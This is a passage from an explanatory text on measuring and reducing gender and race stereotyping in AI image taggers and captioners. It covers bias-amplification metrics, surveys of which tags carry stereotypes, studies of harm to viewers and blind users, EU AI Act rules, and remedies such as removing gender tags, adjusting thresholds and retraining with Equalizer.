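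2. Replace human words that the model never uses with the nearest word that it does use, such as "chair" for "seat", or with a placeholder if nothing is close. Otherwise, the larger human vocabulary would distort the comparison.
3. Train one classifier on the human captions and another on the model's captions. Each tries to guess the person's gender from the remaining words.
4. Multiply each classifier's success by how often the captions mention the object, and divide by how common the gender is. By Bayes' rule, this turns a figure for gender given the caption into an estimate for the object given the gender, which is what A→T requires.
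5. Compare the result for the model, M, with the result for the humans, H:

DBAC = (M − H) ÷ (M + H)

The researchers add a tiny number to the denominator so it can never be zero. The score runs from −1 to 1, and they multiply it by 100. For T→A, they hide the object words instead, and the classifier guesses the object from what is left.

The fourth step relies on the object being the only informative word left in the caption, which is not always true. Nair and colleagues themselves showed that verbs can also carry bias. They selected captions in which a bed, a frisbee or an umbrella appeared equally often with men and women, but the verbs differed. For beds, 30 of the 50 captions about men used a form of "lay" and 20 used "sit", and the numbers were reversed for women. Wang and Russakovsky's measure detected no bias in these captions. The human-caption part of DBAC did, and its value rose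 from 0.64 to 0.89 as the researchers made the verbs more uneven.

#### The masking test

Nair and colleagues repeated the experiment of hiding people with BLIP, a widely used captioning model. They covered part of the person, then the whole person, then the entire box around the person. According to a map of influential pixels, the share of BLIP's evidence for gender outside the person rose from 67% to 75%. The T→A score for gender also rose, from 10 to 17, 29 and 33, but LIC showed no such trend.

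Wang and Russakovsky's simpler measure also rose at every step for gender, so DBAC's advantage was clearer for race, which annotators had recorded as light or dark skin. For race, DBAC rose from 16 to 31, and no other measure rose at every step.

#### Thirteen captioning models

Nair and colleagues then compared 13 models with human captions for COCO. All 13 had negative A→T scores, from −76 for LLaVA to −9 for the captioner that Burns and colleagues trained to rely more on the person. Eight had positive T→A scores, up to 27. The researchers conclude that the models became fairer at predicting objects given a gender, but most became more biased at predicting gender given an object.

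Both halves of this pattern need some caution. The A→T formula multiplies by how often captions mention an object, so a captioner that mentions fewer objects for everyone could get a lower score without treating men and women more alike. Three of the models, including LLaVA, were not trained on COCO's captions, so their scores reflect a difference from those captions, not amplification.

The T→A results depend on which text classifier the researchers used. They trained six classifiers from scratch on COCO captions and built four more from pre-trained language models. With the pre-trained ones, the scores of eight of the 13 captioners changed sign from the main results. BLIP's score appears as +10 in one of the paper's tables and −10 in another. Only five captioners, all older designs, had positive scores both in the main results and with all ten classifiers. For those five, the evidence that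 objects make the gender word more stereotypical is fairly strong. For the others, a developer should try several classifiers before trusting even the sign of the score.

### Combinations of objects and cues without labels

Measuring one label at a time can miss links that appear only in combinations. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each appear more often with men, but pictures with both labels show women more often. The men are often unloading packages outdoors, while the women are unloading laundry or dishes at home. *Men Also Do Laundry* therefore extends both directions of the measure to every combination of labels in the data.

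In the same paper, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang address the problem of opposite changes cancelling out. In a version of imSitu that they had balanced for single labels, the average T→A score was only 0.7 points, but the average size of the changes, ignoring their signs, was 11.9 points. Ignoring the signs counts a weakened stereotype the same as a strengthened one, so they suggest reporting both figures.

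Another problem with signed scores is that a developer could lower the A→T score by withholding a tag from the group that receives it most. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a toolkit for measuring and improving fairness, points this out. For example, the painting tagger that misses six female painters scores −0.075, which looks better than a perfect tagger's score of 0. The toolkit therefore minimises the size of the change, regardless of its sign.

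A different problem is that errors can cancel out in the score when a data set's labels are perfectly balanced. Suppose 20 of 40 women and 20 of 40 men are painting, and a tagger calls 30 of the 40 painters women. The share of painters tagged "woman" is then 0.25 too high, and the share tagged "man" is 0.25 too low. Neither gender appears with painting more often than chance, so y is 0 for both. The formula adds −0.25 and 0.25, so the score is 0 despite the ten errors.

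Such errors can come from things in the pictures that nobody labelled. In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) give the example of hairnets. If women wear them in cooking pictures and men do not, a tagger can learn to use the hairnet to predict gender even though men and women cook equally often. To test the general idea, the researchers balanced COCO pictures with and without sinks by gender, then planted a cue by setting one pixel to a fixed value more often in pictures of men with sinks and women without them. A model trained on these pictures identified sinks with about 55% accuracy when the test pictures lacked the altered pixel and 71% to 75% when they had it. The model had therefore learned the cue, but Wang and Russakovsky's measure gave 0.

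Tokas and colleagues propose an alternative, DPA, which trains a small program to predict the tagger's output from the correct group label or, for the other direction, from the correct task label. It then compares how well this program performs with how well another program, trained to predict the correct labels, performs. In the sink experiment, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.14 as the researchers strengthened the hidden cue.

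DPA gives one total for each direction, so it cannot show which tag is responsible. It also measures how predictable the output is, not whether it follows the original stereotype, so a tagger that reversed a stereotype strongly enough could appear to amplify it. Tokas and colleagues recommend Wang and Russakovsky's measure for data such as hiring records, where rejections naturally outnumber acceptances and equal acceptance rates matter more than equal counts.

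### Where the directions and the routes differ

T→A corresponds only partly to the group-tag route, and A→T only partly to the proxy route. Katzman and colleagues define the routes by the visual features that a tagger uses, whereas these scores depend on labels for groups and tasks.

The tagger in the earlier hair example applied "nurse" to 50 of 200 female doctors and 10 of 200 male doctors. If most nurses in its training data were women, its A→T score is (0.25 − 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.10. Six of those ten men had long hair, and their wrong tags probably came from the same proxy feature as the women's. If the tagger stopped making those six mistakes, its score would rise to 0.115. Errors on long-haired men are evidence of the proxy route, but they lower the score because they raise the rate for men.

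A→T can also be positive when the person's body does not affect the tag. If photographers more often picture women in kitchens, a tagger may add "knife" to more pictures of women because of the room. A reader could infer from the score that gender influenced the object tag, although editing the woman's hair or face would not change the tag. Wang and Russakovsky state that the arrow in their notation is not meant to show a cause.

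T→A has the opposite weakness. It tests whether errors in the gender tag go with labelled activities and objects, so it can miss a group tag that relies on the person's own body. Suppose a tagger calls short-haired women "man" and long-haired men "woman", and mislabels 20% of each gender this way. Among the 30 female and 10 male painters, it mislabels six women and two men, so it tags 26 painters as women instead of 30. Its T→A score is 0.65 − 0.75 = −0.10. The tagger has applied a rigid stereotype about hair, but a developer could read the negative score as a sign that it had weakened a stereotype about painting. Labelling hair length and treating it as one of the tasks would expose this rule, but the test would still miss rules based on features that no one had thought to label.

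The most serious limit of both scores is that they take the data set as the standard. Katzman and colleagues say such measures assume that a system should not worsen differences already present in its training data. A tagger that copies those differences exactly therefore scores zero. COCO's annotators sometimes wrote "man" for snowboarders whose gender was unclear, and a tagger that learned to do the same would show no amplification when tested against their labels. Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) make the same point about zero scores in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*. They also found that amplification in a pre-trained model did not predict amplification after further training for a particular use, so a developer has to measure the finished system.

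Changing the standard can reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on sentences that paired pronouns with occupations. Its T→A score was 0.137 when the standard was an equal split between "he" and "she", but −0.125 for the same output when the standard was the make-up of the American workforce in 2016. The model therefore exaggerates the link between gender and work by the first standard and understates it by the second. Wang and Russakovsky argue that the right standard depends on what the system is for and where people will use it.

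## Deciding which measured errors are stereotyping

A tagger can make more mistakes on one group than on another without repeating any stereotype. In the 2017 study that introduced bias amplification, a model exaggerated the link between men and keyboards, and the researchers treated this as a stereotype. Wang, Bai and colleagues later asked people in the United States which objects American society associates with men or women (*Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, 2025). Nobody who judged "keyboard" linked it with either gender. The model's mistakes still need fixing, but a tester who reports them as stereotyping needs evidence that the stereotype exists.

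Katzman and colleagues advise testers to state which harm they mean to measure. Together with the surveys, that advice suggests a procedure with three steps:

1. Write the stereotype down as a sentence before looking at the results, such as "women in medicine are nurses". "Gender and jobs" is too vague, because almost any gap would fit it.
2. Check that the errors fit the sentence. The group it names must receive the wrong tag more often than other groups do.
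3. Say whom the errors harm, and how.

The tagger in the example wrongly applied "nurse" to 50 of 200 female doctors and 10 of 200 male doctors. The errors on women repeat the stereotype, while the errors on men go against it. The tester can compare these with errors on a tag that carries no gender stereotype, such as "bowl". If the tagger also wrongly adds "bowl" to five times as many women as men, it may just describe pictures of women less well, and the stereotype explains less of the gap in "nurse". The "nurse" errors harm women as a group because they put women in the subordinate job. If "nurse" replaces "doctor", a search of the collection for doctors will also find fewer women.

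The third step matters because people recognise many stereotypes that seem harmless. Most participants in the survey linked ties with men, and one called this just a fashion choice. Because Katzman and colleagues' definition of a stereotype requires a harmful hierarchy, a tester who finds that a system tags ties too often in images of men would have to explain how the error affects anyone's standing, for instance by suggesting that office work is for men.

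### Five families of measurement

Katzman and colleagues sorted the existing ways of testing taggers into five families and gave examples of how each can detect stereotyping:

| Family | What the tester does | Example of stereotyping |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Looks for tags, pictures or pairings already judged to be a problem | The vocabulary contains "boyish" and "girly" |
| Distribution | Compares how often groups receive each tag | Men receive job tags more often than other people |
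| Performance | Compares accuracy between groups | "Doctor" is more accurate for men than for other people |
| Perturbation | Changes one aspect of a picture, or compares closely matched pictures | Standard portraits of male and female politicians receive different tags |
| Internals | Examines what the tagger computes | The tagger focuses on a truck when it wrongly applies "man" |

Katzman and colleagues found that a tester can use every family of measurement methods to measure every type of representational harm. For example, comparing distributions can show that men receive more job tags, which is stereotyping, or that white people are tagged "beautiful" more often than others, which is demeaning. It can also show that a tagger names dishes from rich countries but calls dishes from poorer ones "food", which is erasing, or that gender tags vary with hair length, which Katzman and colleagues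 treat as reifying. A reader who knows only that two distributions differ therefore cannot tell which harm the tester was looking for.

No family of tests is enough by itself. An incidence test misses any problem that nobody thought to list, and a performance test misses tags that are correct but applied selectively. Perturbation and internals tests give the best evidence about which route produced an error, but they do not show that the error is a stereotype. For example, if lengthening people's hair makes a tagger add "bowl", the tester has found a proxy feature, but no familiar belief links women with bowls.

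### Wrong words in captions

*Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* shows how much of this judgement a program can make before a person has to take over. The researchers tested VinVL, a leading captioning system at the time. They started from the idea that a wrong word may come from a stereotype. For example, if a caption describes a Black person with a gun that is not in the picture, a racial stereotype is the likely reason.

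The researchers looked for three kinds of suspect word. Some name a property that no picture can show. Others are more specific than the evidence allows, such as "apple" where human labellers could say only "fruit". The rest name something that could be seen in a picture but is missing from this one, which they call a hallucination. To find the words most likely to involve a stereotype, they calculated P(group, word) − P(group) × P(word), the measure from the earlier "caring" example, for each word and group. Each word's score was its highest value for any group.

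In a hypothetical set of 1,000 captions, half are for pictures of women. "Baby" appears in 40 captions, 32 of them for women, so its score is 0.032 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.012. "Apple" also appears in 40, but only 21 are for women, so its score is 0.001 and the cut-off of 0.005 would remove it. The researchers then ranked the remaining cases by how often the captioner used each word wrongly, because a repeated error is more likely than a single one to reflect a stereotype.

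This search flagged 65% of the 17,360 COCO captions. Hallucinations made up 68% of the flagged cases, overly specific words 9%, and properties that a picture cannot show the rest. The researchers call the 65% an "overinclusive" upper bound, partly because of mistakes in matching words such as "street" and "road". Human labellers also overlook things, so a real object that nobody labelled counts as a hallucination. Many real errors have nothing to do with a stereotype, and the 65% appears to include every suspect word, even those with no link to a group. The researchers say that a person must interpret the highest-ranked cases.

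The figure is an upper bound only on stereotyping through wrong words. A caption can also stereotype by leaving things out, which the researchers measured separately.

### Asking people which tags carry a stereotype

Wang and colleagues tested the usual assumptions about stereotypes by surveying 40 men and 40 women in the United States. Each person judged 20 of the 80 kinds of object in COCO, so each object received about 20 judgements. Participants reported how they thought American society sees each object, not what they personally believed. For 13 objects, more than half of the people judging the object linked it with a gender. They linked handbags and wine glasses with women, for example, and ties and trucks with men. Nobody linked 18 of the objects with either gender.

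For Open Images, a larger collection, a new group of 120 people marked 249 of 600 objects as stereotyped, or 42%, compared with 16% for COCO. Part of the difference may come from a change in the survey. In *Measuring stereotype harm from machine learning errors*, an earlier draft of the study, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out that the COCO survey asked people to explain every stereotype they marked, while the second survey did not. People may have marked fewer COCO objects to avoid writing explanations. The researchers also warn that a 50% cut-off favours the majority's view, so it can miss a stereotype that mainly the people it concerns would recognise.

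The researchers then checked whether bias amplification picks out the same objects. They took the objects with the most amplification, as many as there were stereotyped objects, and counted the overlap:

| | 2017 measure | Directional measure | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 13 stereotyped objects | 7 | 6 | about 2 |
| Open Images, 249 stereotyped objects | 124 | 120 | about 103 |

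On COCO, both measures did better than chance but missed about half the stereotypes. On Open Images, they did little better than picking objects at random. For the stereotyped objects in that dataset, they identified the gender of the stereotype correctly only 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A developer who works down a list of amplification scores could therefore spend much of their effort on errors that few people would call stereotypes.

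Predicting stereotypes from the meanings of words did not work well enough either. The best program Wang and colleagues trained would rank a stereotyped object above a neutral one about 74% of the time. It wrongly labeled "soap dispenser" a stereotype and missed "handbag". Newer language models may do better, but the researchers would still ask people, who can explain their answers.

The explanations help with the third step of the procedure, because people who agree that a stereotype exists may disagree about what it is. Participants linked cats with women because of the phrase "cat lady", a belief that women prefer cats to dogs, and the use of "kittens" or "cougars" to describe women. Of the reasons they gave for why a stereotype was harmful, 40% concerned exclusion, such as people looking down on a man who cooks dinner, and 26% concerned pressure to conform, such as the expectation that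 women must cook dinner.

Other researchers also separate finding a pattern from judging it. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stories written by language models, first identified statistical links between characters' demographic attributes. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom then judged how harmful the links were, with about eight people rating each link. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which tests image generators, 12 raters first decided whether a claim was a real stereotype and then scored how strongly each picture reflected it. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.65 for gender but only 0.37 for disability. A small panel may therefore be enough to judge gender stereotypes in tags such as "nurse", but not to judge tags that describe disabled people. Those tags would need more raters, preferably including people with the disability.

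### Changed beliefs and felt harm

An error can match a stereotype without measurably affecting the people who see it. Wang and colleagues looked for two kinds of effect. Pragmatic harm occurs when people come to believe worse things about a group, feel worse towards it or treat it worse. Experiential harm is the distress that people report when they learn of the error.

To measure pragmatic harm, the researchers showed 600 people a page of search results from an imaginary photo album. Each page had eight pictures, five correct and three wrong, all labeled as such. For "oven", the three wrong pictures showed women in one version and men in another. A third version used the same pictures as the first, but the search word was "bowl". Every correct picture contained both an oven and a bowl, so they could change the stereotype without changing the pictures. They ran a similar test with hair dryers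 and toothbrushes.

Participants then estimated who uses ovens and who tends to be the homemaker, rated women's warmth and competence, and answered questions about their emotions towards women and about sexist attitudes. They also tagged and captioned new pictures. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any of these measures, although they had expected one.

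This is weak evidence that such errors are harmless. Participants saw only three wrong pictures, and most had presumably known the stereotype about women and ovens for years. Pictures can have more effect in other conditions. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022) showed 130 people image search results for jobs that few Americans know, such as "peruker" (a wig maker). The results showed either nine men for each woman or equal numbers. Wang and colleagues report that these results did change beliefs. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), people who spent longer looking at online images showed a stronger automatic association of men with science than a control group did. The researchers call that result suggestive, and these people did not differ significantly from those who had read text instead. Both studies tested how pictures affect beliefs,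 but neither used tagging errors, so they don't show what a wrong tag adds.

Felt harm was easier to detect. Wang and colleagues described errors to 100 people, who rated how personally harmful they found each one from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that repeat a stereotype 1.06 points higher than neutral errors. For men, the difference was 0.18 points, too small to distinguish from zero. According to the earlier draft, women's ratings rose about as much for stereotypes about men, such as neckties, as for stereotypes about women. People can therefore feel harmed by errors that stereotype a group they don't belong to.

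A larger experiment asked 300 people how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt about errors involving 40 stereotyped and 20 neutral objects. It also included errors that break a stereotype, such as "skirt" on a man. The figures for those errors compared with neutral ones come from the earlier draft:

| Participants | Error repeats a stereotype, compared with neutral | Error breaks a stereotype, compared with neutral | Difference |
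|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.67 | +0.42 | +0.25 |
| Men | +0.33 | +0.67 | −0.34 |

Women and men both minded errors that repeated or broke a stereotype more than they minded neutral errors, but women minded repeated stereotypes more and men minded broken ones more. All the effects were under one point on a ten-point scale.

Clothing and cosmetics explain much of the men's reaction. For objects that people cannot wear, men showed no clear difference in how they rated the two kinds of error, while women rated errors that repeat a stereotype 0.49 points worse than errors that break one. For things people can wear, the published estimates imply that men rated errors that break a stereotype about 1 point worse and women about 0.2 points worse. Wang and colleagues had not planned this comparison. They suggest that the reaction to lipstick on a man may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility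 towards transgender people, and they argue that developers should give such reactions less weight. People's reports of harm are therefore evidence about an error, but someone still has to judge the reasons for them.

### Ranking errors from the two routes

Wang and colleagues studied the effects of wrong tags, whatever their cause, and all their tags named objects. They did not compare the group-tag route with the proxy route, so any ranking of errors by route is an inference from their results.

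The results apply most directly to role tags, since "oven" does not name a group. They support fixing a tag that repeats a recognised stereotype before a neutral one, even if the neutral tag is wrong somewhat more often. If a tagger wrongly adds "bowl" to 40 pictures of women and "oven" to 30, it is better to start with "oven". The ratings show a difference in average distress, which is not enough to work out how many wrong "bowl" tags are as bad as one wrong "oven" tag.

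The experiments provide less evidence about group tags. When a tagger applies "man" to a female snowboarder, it misgenders her and also repeats the stereotype that snowboarders are men. None of the experiments asked about being misgendered, and the researchers recruited only people who identified as men or women. A wrong "man" tag could feel much worse than a wrong "oven" tag, particularly to a transgender woman, but we can't tell from these data.

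A tester can at least count the two harms separately. In the earlier example, the tagger misgendered 30% of the female snowboarders. Its error rate in a plain street was 8%, so only the other 22 points could reflect a stereotype about snowboarding. They count as stereotyping only if people associate snowboarding with men and the tester has ruled out a male default.

Ranking group-tag errors by felt harm alone could also prioritize the wrong ones. Clarifai tagged about a quarter of the men in the dress shop as women. Some men might find that upsetting for the same reason they objected to lipstick on a man, a reason Wang and colleagues would discount. A transgender man tagged as a woman has a different complaint, because the tag denies his identity. A survey that records only a 0-to-9 rating would treat the two complaints alike, so it also needs to ask people why they object.

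## Correcting group tags: removing, withholding or retraining

A developer whose tagger labels female snowboarders "man" can remove the gender tags, withhold them when the evidence is weak, or retrain the model to use better evidence. Removal is the simplest option and the only one certain to stop the errors, but it also deletes the correct gender tags.

### Removing gender tags

If a captioner writes "person" wherever it would have written "man" or "woman", it no longer predicts gender, so a snowboard in the picture cannot affect that prediction. Wang and Russakovsky point out that its T→A score is then necessarily zero. In the earlier example of 400 snowboarding pictures, removal would delete all 36 wrong gender tags along with 364 correct ones. Wang and Russakovsky think that few applications have a good reason to predict a sensitive attribute like gender.

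The developer also has to remove words that imply a gender, such as "bride" and "waitress". With a captioner, it also matters whether gender words are removed before training or from the finished caption. Most captioners write one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it. Captions usually start with the person, so "man" can influence everything that follows. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) gives the example of a captioner that added "in a suit and tie" because it had already written "man". Changing "man" to "person" in the finished caption would leave the suit and tie. Training the captioner on captions without gender words avoids this influence, although the model could still link a man's appearance with a suit.

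In 2020, Google removed the tags "man" and "woman" from Cloud Vision, its commercial tagging service, and replaced them with "person". VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes the company's explanation that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". This objection applies to correct gender tags as well as wrong ones, so a more accurate tagger would not resolve it.

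*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reports that Amazon's service was still predicting "male" or "female" from faces in April 2021, and that Microsoft's captions seemed to mention gender in some cases but not others. Facebook left gender out of its automatic descriptions for blind users. Its engineers began with 200 concepts that people often picked out in photos and rejected 103 of them, including the gender words. They kept "beard" and "jewellery", which can still suggest a gender to a listener. Companies revise these policies, so a customer should test a service with a few pictures before relying on any published account of its tags.

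### The EU's rules on biometric categorisation

In the European Union, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, may limit which group tags a developer can offer. It regulates biometric categorisation, which means using AI to assign people to categories based on biometric data such as facial images. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that do this to infer an individual's race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation. The list does not include gender, but a tagger that infers "Asian" from a face could fall under the ban. The ban does not cover labelling lawfully acquired data sets, such as labelling test pictures by race.

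Biometric categorisation that the Act permits can still count as "high-risk", according to Biometric Update's *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain*. Providers of high-risk systems have duties, such as assessing risks, that were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) postponed them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in biometrics, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

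It is less clear which taggers the rules cover. The Act's definition excludes categorisation that is a minor but strictly necessary part of another commercial service. It also requires the use of biometric data, so it may not cover a tagger that writes "man" because it has detected a snowboard. The more a system relies on the person's face or body, as the retraining methods below intend, the more clearly it seems to fit the definition.

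### What removal costs blind users

Katzman and colleagues describe how reducing one of their representational harms can cause another. Removing group tags stops a system from presenting groups as fixed and visible, and it can protect people whom a tag would expose to violence, surveillance or job loss. But it can also erase those groups, since a tagger without group tags could never tag the suffragists in the earlier example as women. Katzman and colleagues add that naming a privileged group that usually goes unnamed, such as men, can draw attention to its privilege.

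A sighted person can see what the tags leave out of a picture, but for many blind people the description may be all there is. For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender. These participants could benefit from descriptions of appearance and were also among the people AI systems most often misdescribe.

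Most participants wanted to know more about the people in pictures than descriptions currently provide. Nineteen said that appearance was especially important when a conversation concerned identity. One man got into an argument online with an activist who told him that he was talking to her as men typically talk to women. He had not known that she was a woman. Another participant learned only by chance that a colleague who complained about unequal pay was Black, and regretted not having had such conversations with her earlier. Ten wanted the information when looking for a particular perspective, for example when seeking a business with a Black owner.

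Among the same participants, nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender people said that being misrepresented had significantly harmed them, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. One participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried Microsoft's Seeing AI app on pictures of themselves. The app described the participant sometimes as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man.

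When Bennett and colleagues asked whether companies should release AI descriptions of appearance that might be biased, six participants said yes, nine said not yet and ten doubted that AI was suitable for the task. The researchers recruited through activist groups, so the participants had probably thought about these questions more than most screen reader users. Their answers are evidence that blind users disagree, but can't be used to estimate how common each view is.

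#### Describing appearance instead of naming a group

Participants agreed much more about wording. When the writer could not ask the person shown, 24 of the 25 preferred visual details, such as skin tone, hairstyle and clothing, to words for race or gender. A description could say "a person with long hair in a red dress" and leave the listener to decide what that suggests.

Some museums follow a similar policy. According to Hanley and colleagues, the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago tells its staff to write "person" unless someone's gender is "clearly evident and verifiable". Cooper Hewitt, a design museum in New York, also allows gender words where a person clearly performs a gender. Both museums recommend describing visible skin tone. Their staff can look up who is in a picture, which is feasible for a collection of about 2,500 works but not for the 350 million images that people were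 uploading to Facebook each day.

Hanley and colleagues see the appeal of this approach because it gives blind people some of the evidence that sighted people use, and because a listener's private guess does less harm than a label that a company attaches to someone in public. But the company still chooses which evidence to give. Sighted people judge gender from many small cues that a tagger cannot list, so listeners give too much weight to the few it does mention. If a description contains only "person" and "red nail polish", a listener may take the nail polish as proof of gender, even though the program itself no longer links the two.

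A few of the non-binary and transgender participants had a different objection. They wanted descriptions to affirm their gender by stating it correctly, which neither a neutral word nor a list of clothes can do. Participants suggested that a platform could take this information from people's profiles, for instance from their chosen pronouns, instead of guessing it from the picture. Twenty-four of the 25 thought people should be able to control how AI describes them and to opt in or out. Those who had not told everyone their gender also wanted to decide who would hear which description.

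### How the intended use decides

Katzman and colleagues suggest that what a tagger is used for can help settle the conflict. A social media platform might remove tags to avoid stereotyping or demeaning people, while the makers of a tool for blind users might decide that erasing groups is worse than sometimes getting a tag wrong. Facebook's descriptions fit both cases because they serve blind people on a social media platform. The company chose to remove gender, partly because a blind user cannot check a tag and might make an embarrassing comment based on a wrong one. Blind users' dependence on the descriptions is therefore a reason both to include gender and to leave it out.

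Hanley and colleagues distinguish three doubts a developer should consider about each tag. The system may be inaccurate, the category may not be visible in a picture, or the information may be irrelevant to the picture and the people looking at it. Resolving one does not resolve the others. For example, a tagger may recognise wheelchairs reliably, and a wheelchair is visible, but mentioning it in every picture of someone who uses one could draw unwanted attention to their disability.

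The same three doubts lead to different decisions about the tag "woman", depending on how the system is used. In a personal photo library that sorts pictures by place and activity, users would lose almost nothing if the tag were removed. In an archive of news photographs, a historian may need to find pictures of women at work, so removing the tag would make part of the archive hard to search. The archive can often take the information from original captions and records, which are better evidence than a tagger's guess. A tool that describes strangers to blind people has no such records, so its developer has to choose between a neutral word, a description of appearance and a guess that will sometimes be wrong. The developer would do well to let users set the level of detail.

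### Withholding a tag when the evidence is weak

A tagger can name a gender when its confidence is high and write "person" otherwise. Facebook used a strict version of this rule for a few sensitive concepts, requiring confidence as high as 98%.

Suppose a developer applies such a rule to the 400 snowboarding pictures, so that the tagger writes "person" whenever its scores for "man" and "woman" are close:

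| | Correct gender | Wrong gender | "Person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women, before | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 women, after | 48 | 12 | 40 |
| 300 men, before | 294 | 6 | 0 |
| 300 men, after | 268 | 2 | 30 |

The share of women with the wrong tag falls from 30% to 12%. But the tagger now withholds gender from 40% of the women and only 10% of the men, because its confidence scores were lower for women to begin with. A search for female snowboarders finds 48 of them instead of 70. Withholding the tag reduces misgendering but increases erasure, and both mostly affect women.

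The 12 remaining errors show a more basic limit, which is that a score measures how strongly the evidence supports a tag but does not identify the evidence. A snowboard alone can produce a high score for "man", and a higher threshold will not prevent that mistake. Developers could check for it by running the picture again with the person covered. If the score for "man" hardly changes, it came from the scene, and the tagger should withhold the tag however high the score is.

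#### Moving the threshold without withholding anything

The 2017 model that exaggerated the link between men and keyboards also applied "man" too often overall. Wang and Russakovsky raised its threshold for "man" until the share of people with that tag matched the true share. This reduced amplification, as measured in the 2017 study, from 0.040 to 0.001. The 2017 study's remedy, which adjusted the predictions for the whole test set together, had reduced it only to 0.021.

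This change recalibrated the labels rather than withholding them. Among 1,000 people, the original threshold would label 756 as men and the new one would label 712. The other 44, who had the lowest scores among those originally labelled "man", would be labelled "woman" rather than "person". Developers can change the threshold without retraining anything, and this result is a good reason to check it before trying something more expensive.

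The 2017 measure compares shares, so a man wrongly labelled "woman" can cancel out a woman wrongly labelled "man". Many gender tags could therefore be wrong despite the figure of 0.001. Because a single threshold applies to every scene, it can reduce a general tendency to answer "man" but cannot remove a specific link between snowboards and men. In the earlier comparison of a garage and a nursery, a higher threshold would lower the share of "man" in both places but could leave a large difference between them.

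The right threshold also depends on the pictures. Wang and Russakovsky set their threshold using the share of men expected from the training data. A photo library with equal numbers of men and women might need a different one, and its owner may not know the true share. Burns and colleagues similarly criticize the 2017 remedy for needing access to all the test pictures at once and assuming that they resemble the training pictures.

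### Retraining a captioner to look at the person

Burns and colleagues tried to change the evidence a captioner uses, starting with two simple remedies for a standard model. The first showed the model pictures of women as often as pictures of men during training. This barely helped, perhaps because the numbers could still be unequal for each object or activity. The second penalized errors on the words "man" and "woman" ten times as heavily. The captioner then named the correct gender more often, but it also stopped using neutral words in most doubtful cases and misgendered more men.

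A captioning model is trained by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the model's output is wrong. An ordinary captioning model has a loss for failing to match the human caption, and Equalizer adds two more losses.

The first addition, the Appearance Confusion Loss, uses a copy of the picture in which a flat colour covers the person. The snowboard and the slope are still visible, but the rider is not, so the model should have no preference between the two gender words:

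confusion loss = | P(woman) − P(man) |

Here P(woman) is the model's probability that the next word is "woman", and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. If the model gives "man" 0.6 and "woman" 0.1 when only the snowboard is visible, the loss is 0.5. The loss falls to zero if the model gives both words the same probability, for example 0.1 each with a higher probability for "person".

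The Confident Loss applies to the original picture, where the person is visible. For a picture of a woman, it is approximately:

confident loss = P(man) ÷ P(woman)

If the model gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, the loss is 0.4. For a picture of a man, the two gender probabilities swap places in the formula. Because the formula leaves out "person", the model can distinguish between the gender words without having to use either. The remedy that multiplied the penalty by ten, by contrast, treated "person" as a mistake if the human caption named a gender.

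The researchers added the three losses, giving the confusion loss ten times the weight of the others. Training also required outlines of the people in the pictures, which COCO provides. For other collections, a program that detects people could supply them.

#### What Equalizer changed

Burns and colleagues got these results on their COCO test pictures:

| Captioner | Women: correct | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: correct | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
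|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 47.7% | 33.8% | 18.5% | 75.9% | 4.4% | 19.7% |
| Gender words count ten times | 60.6% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 87.8% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

Equalizer cut the share of women given the wrong gender from 34.1% to 13.0%. About half of that improvement came from identifying more women correctly and half from using more neutral words. Among captions that named a gender, the error rate for women fell from 42% to 18%. For men, the corresponding rate rose from 5% to 7%, and the share correctly identified as men fell by 16 percentage points. A developer who wants to avoid misgendering would accept that drop, but one who wants pictures to be easy to search by gender might not.

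Equalizer also seems to have used neutral words where they were appropriate. The researchers compared the models' captions with the human ones and treated a picture as gendered only if at least three of its five human captions named a gender. By that standard, Equalizer chose between "man", "woman" and a neutral word more accurately than the other models.

Results for individual objects were less consistent. The error rate fell from 30% to 18% for pictures with umbrellas and from 28% to 18% for kitchens, both of which appear relatively often with women. It rose slightly for snowboards, from 7.3% to 8.1%, and more for baseball, from 7.2% to 11.3%. These rates combine men and women, so we can't tell from them whether the model called fewer female snowboarders "man". A version with only the Confident Loss had an error rate of 3.1% on snowboards, so a developer who cares about particular scenes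 should test each loss separately.

Equalizer still relied partly on things other than the person. When it wrote "man", the most important point in the picture fell on the person 51% of the time, compared with 40% for the standard captioner. The confusion loss was meant to make Equalizer describe equal numbers of men and women when the people were covered, but it still described almost twice as many men, so the training left part of its default to "man" in place.

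### Separating the gender tag from the rest of the caption

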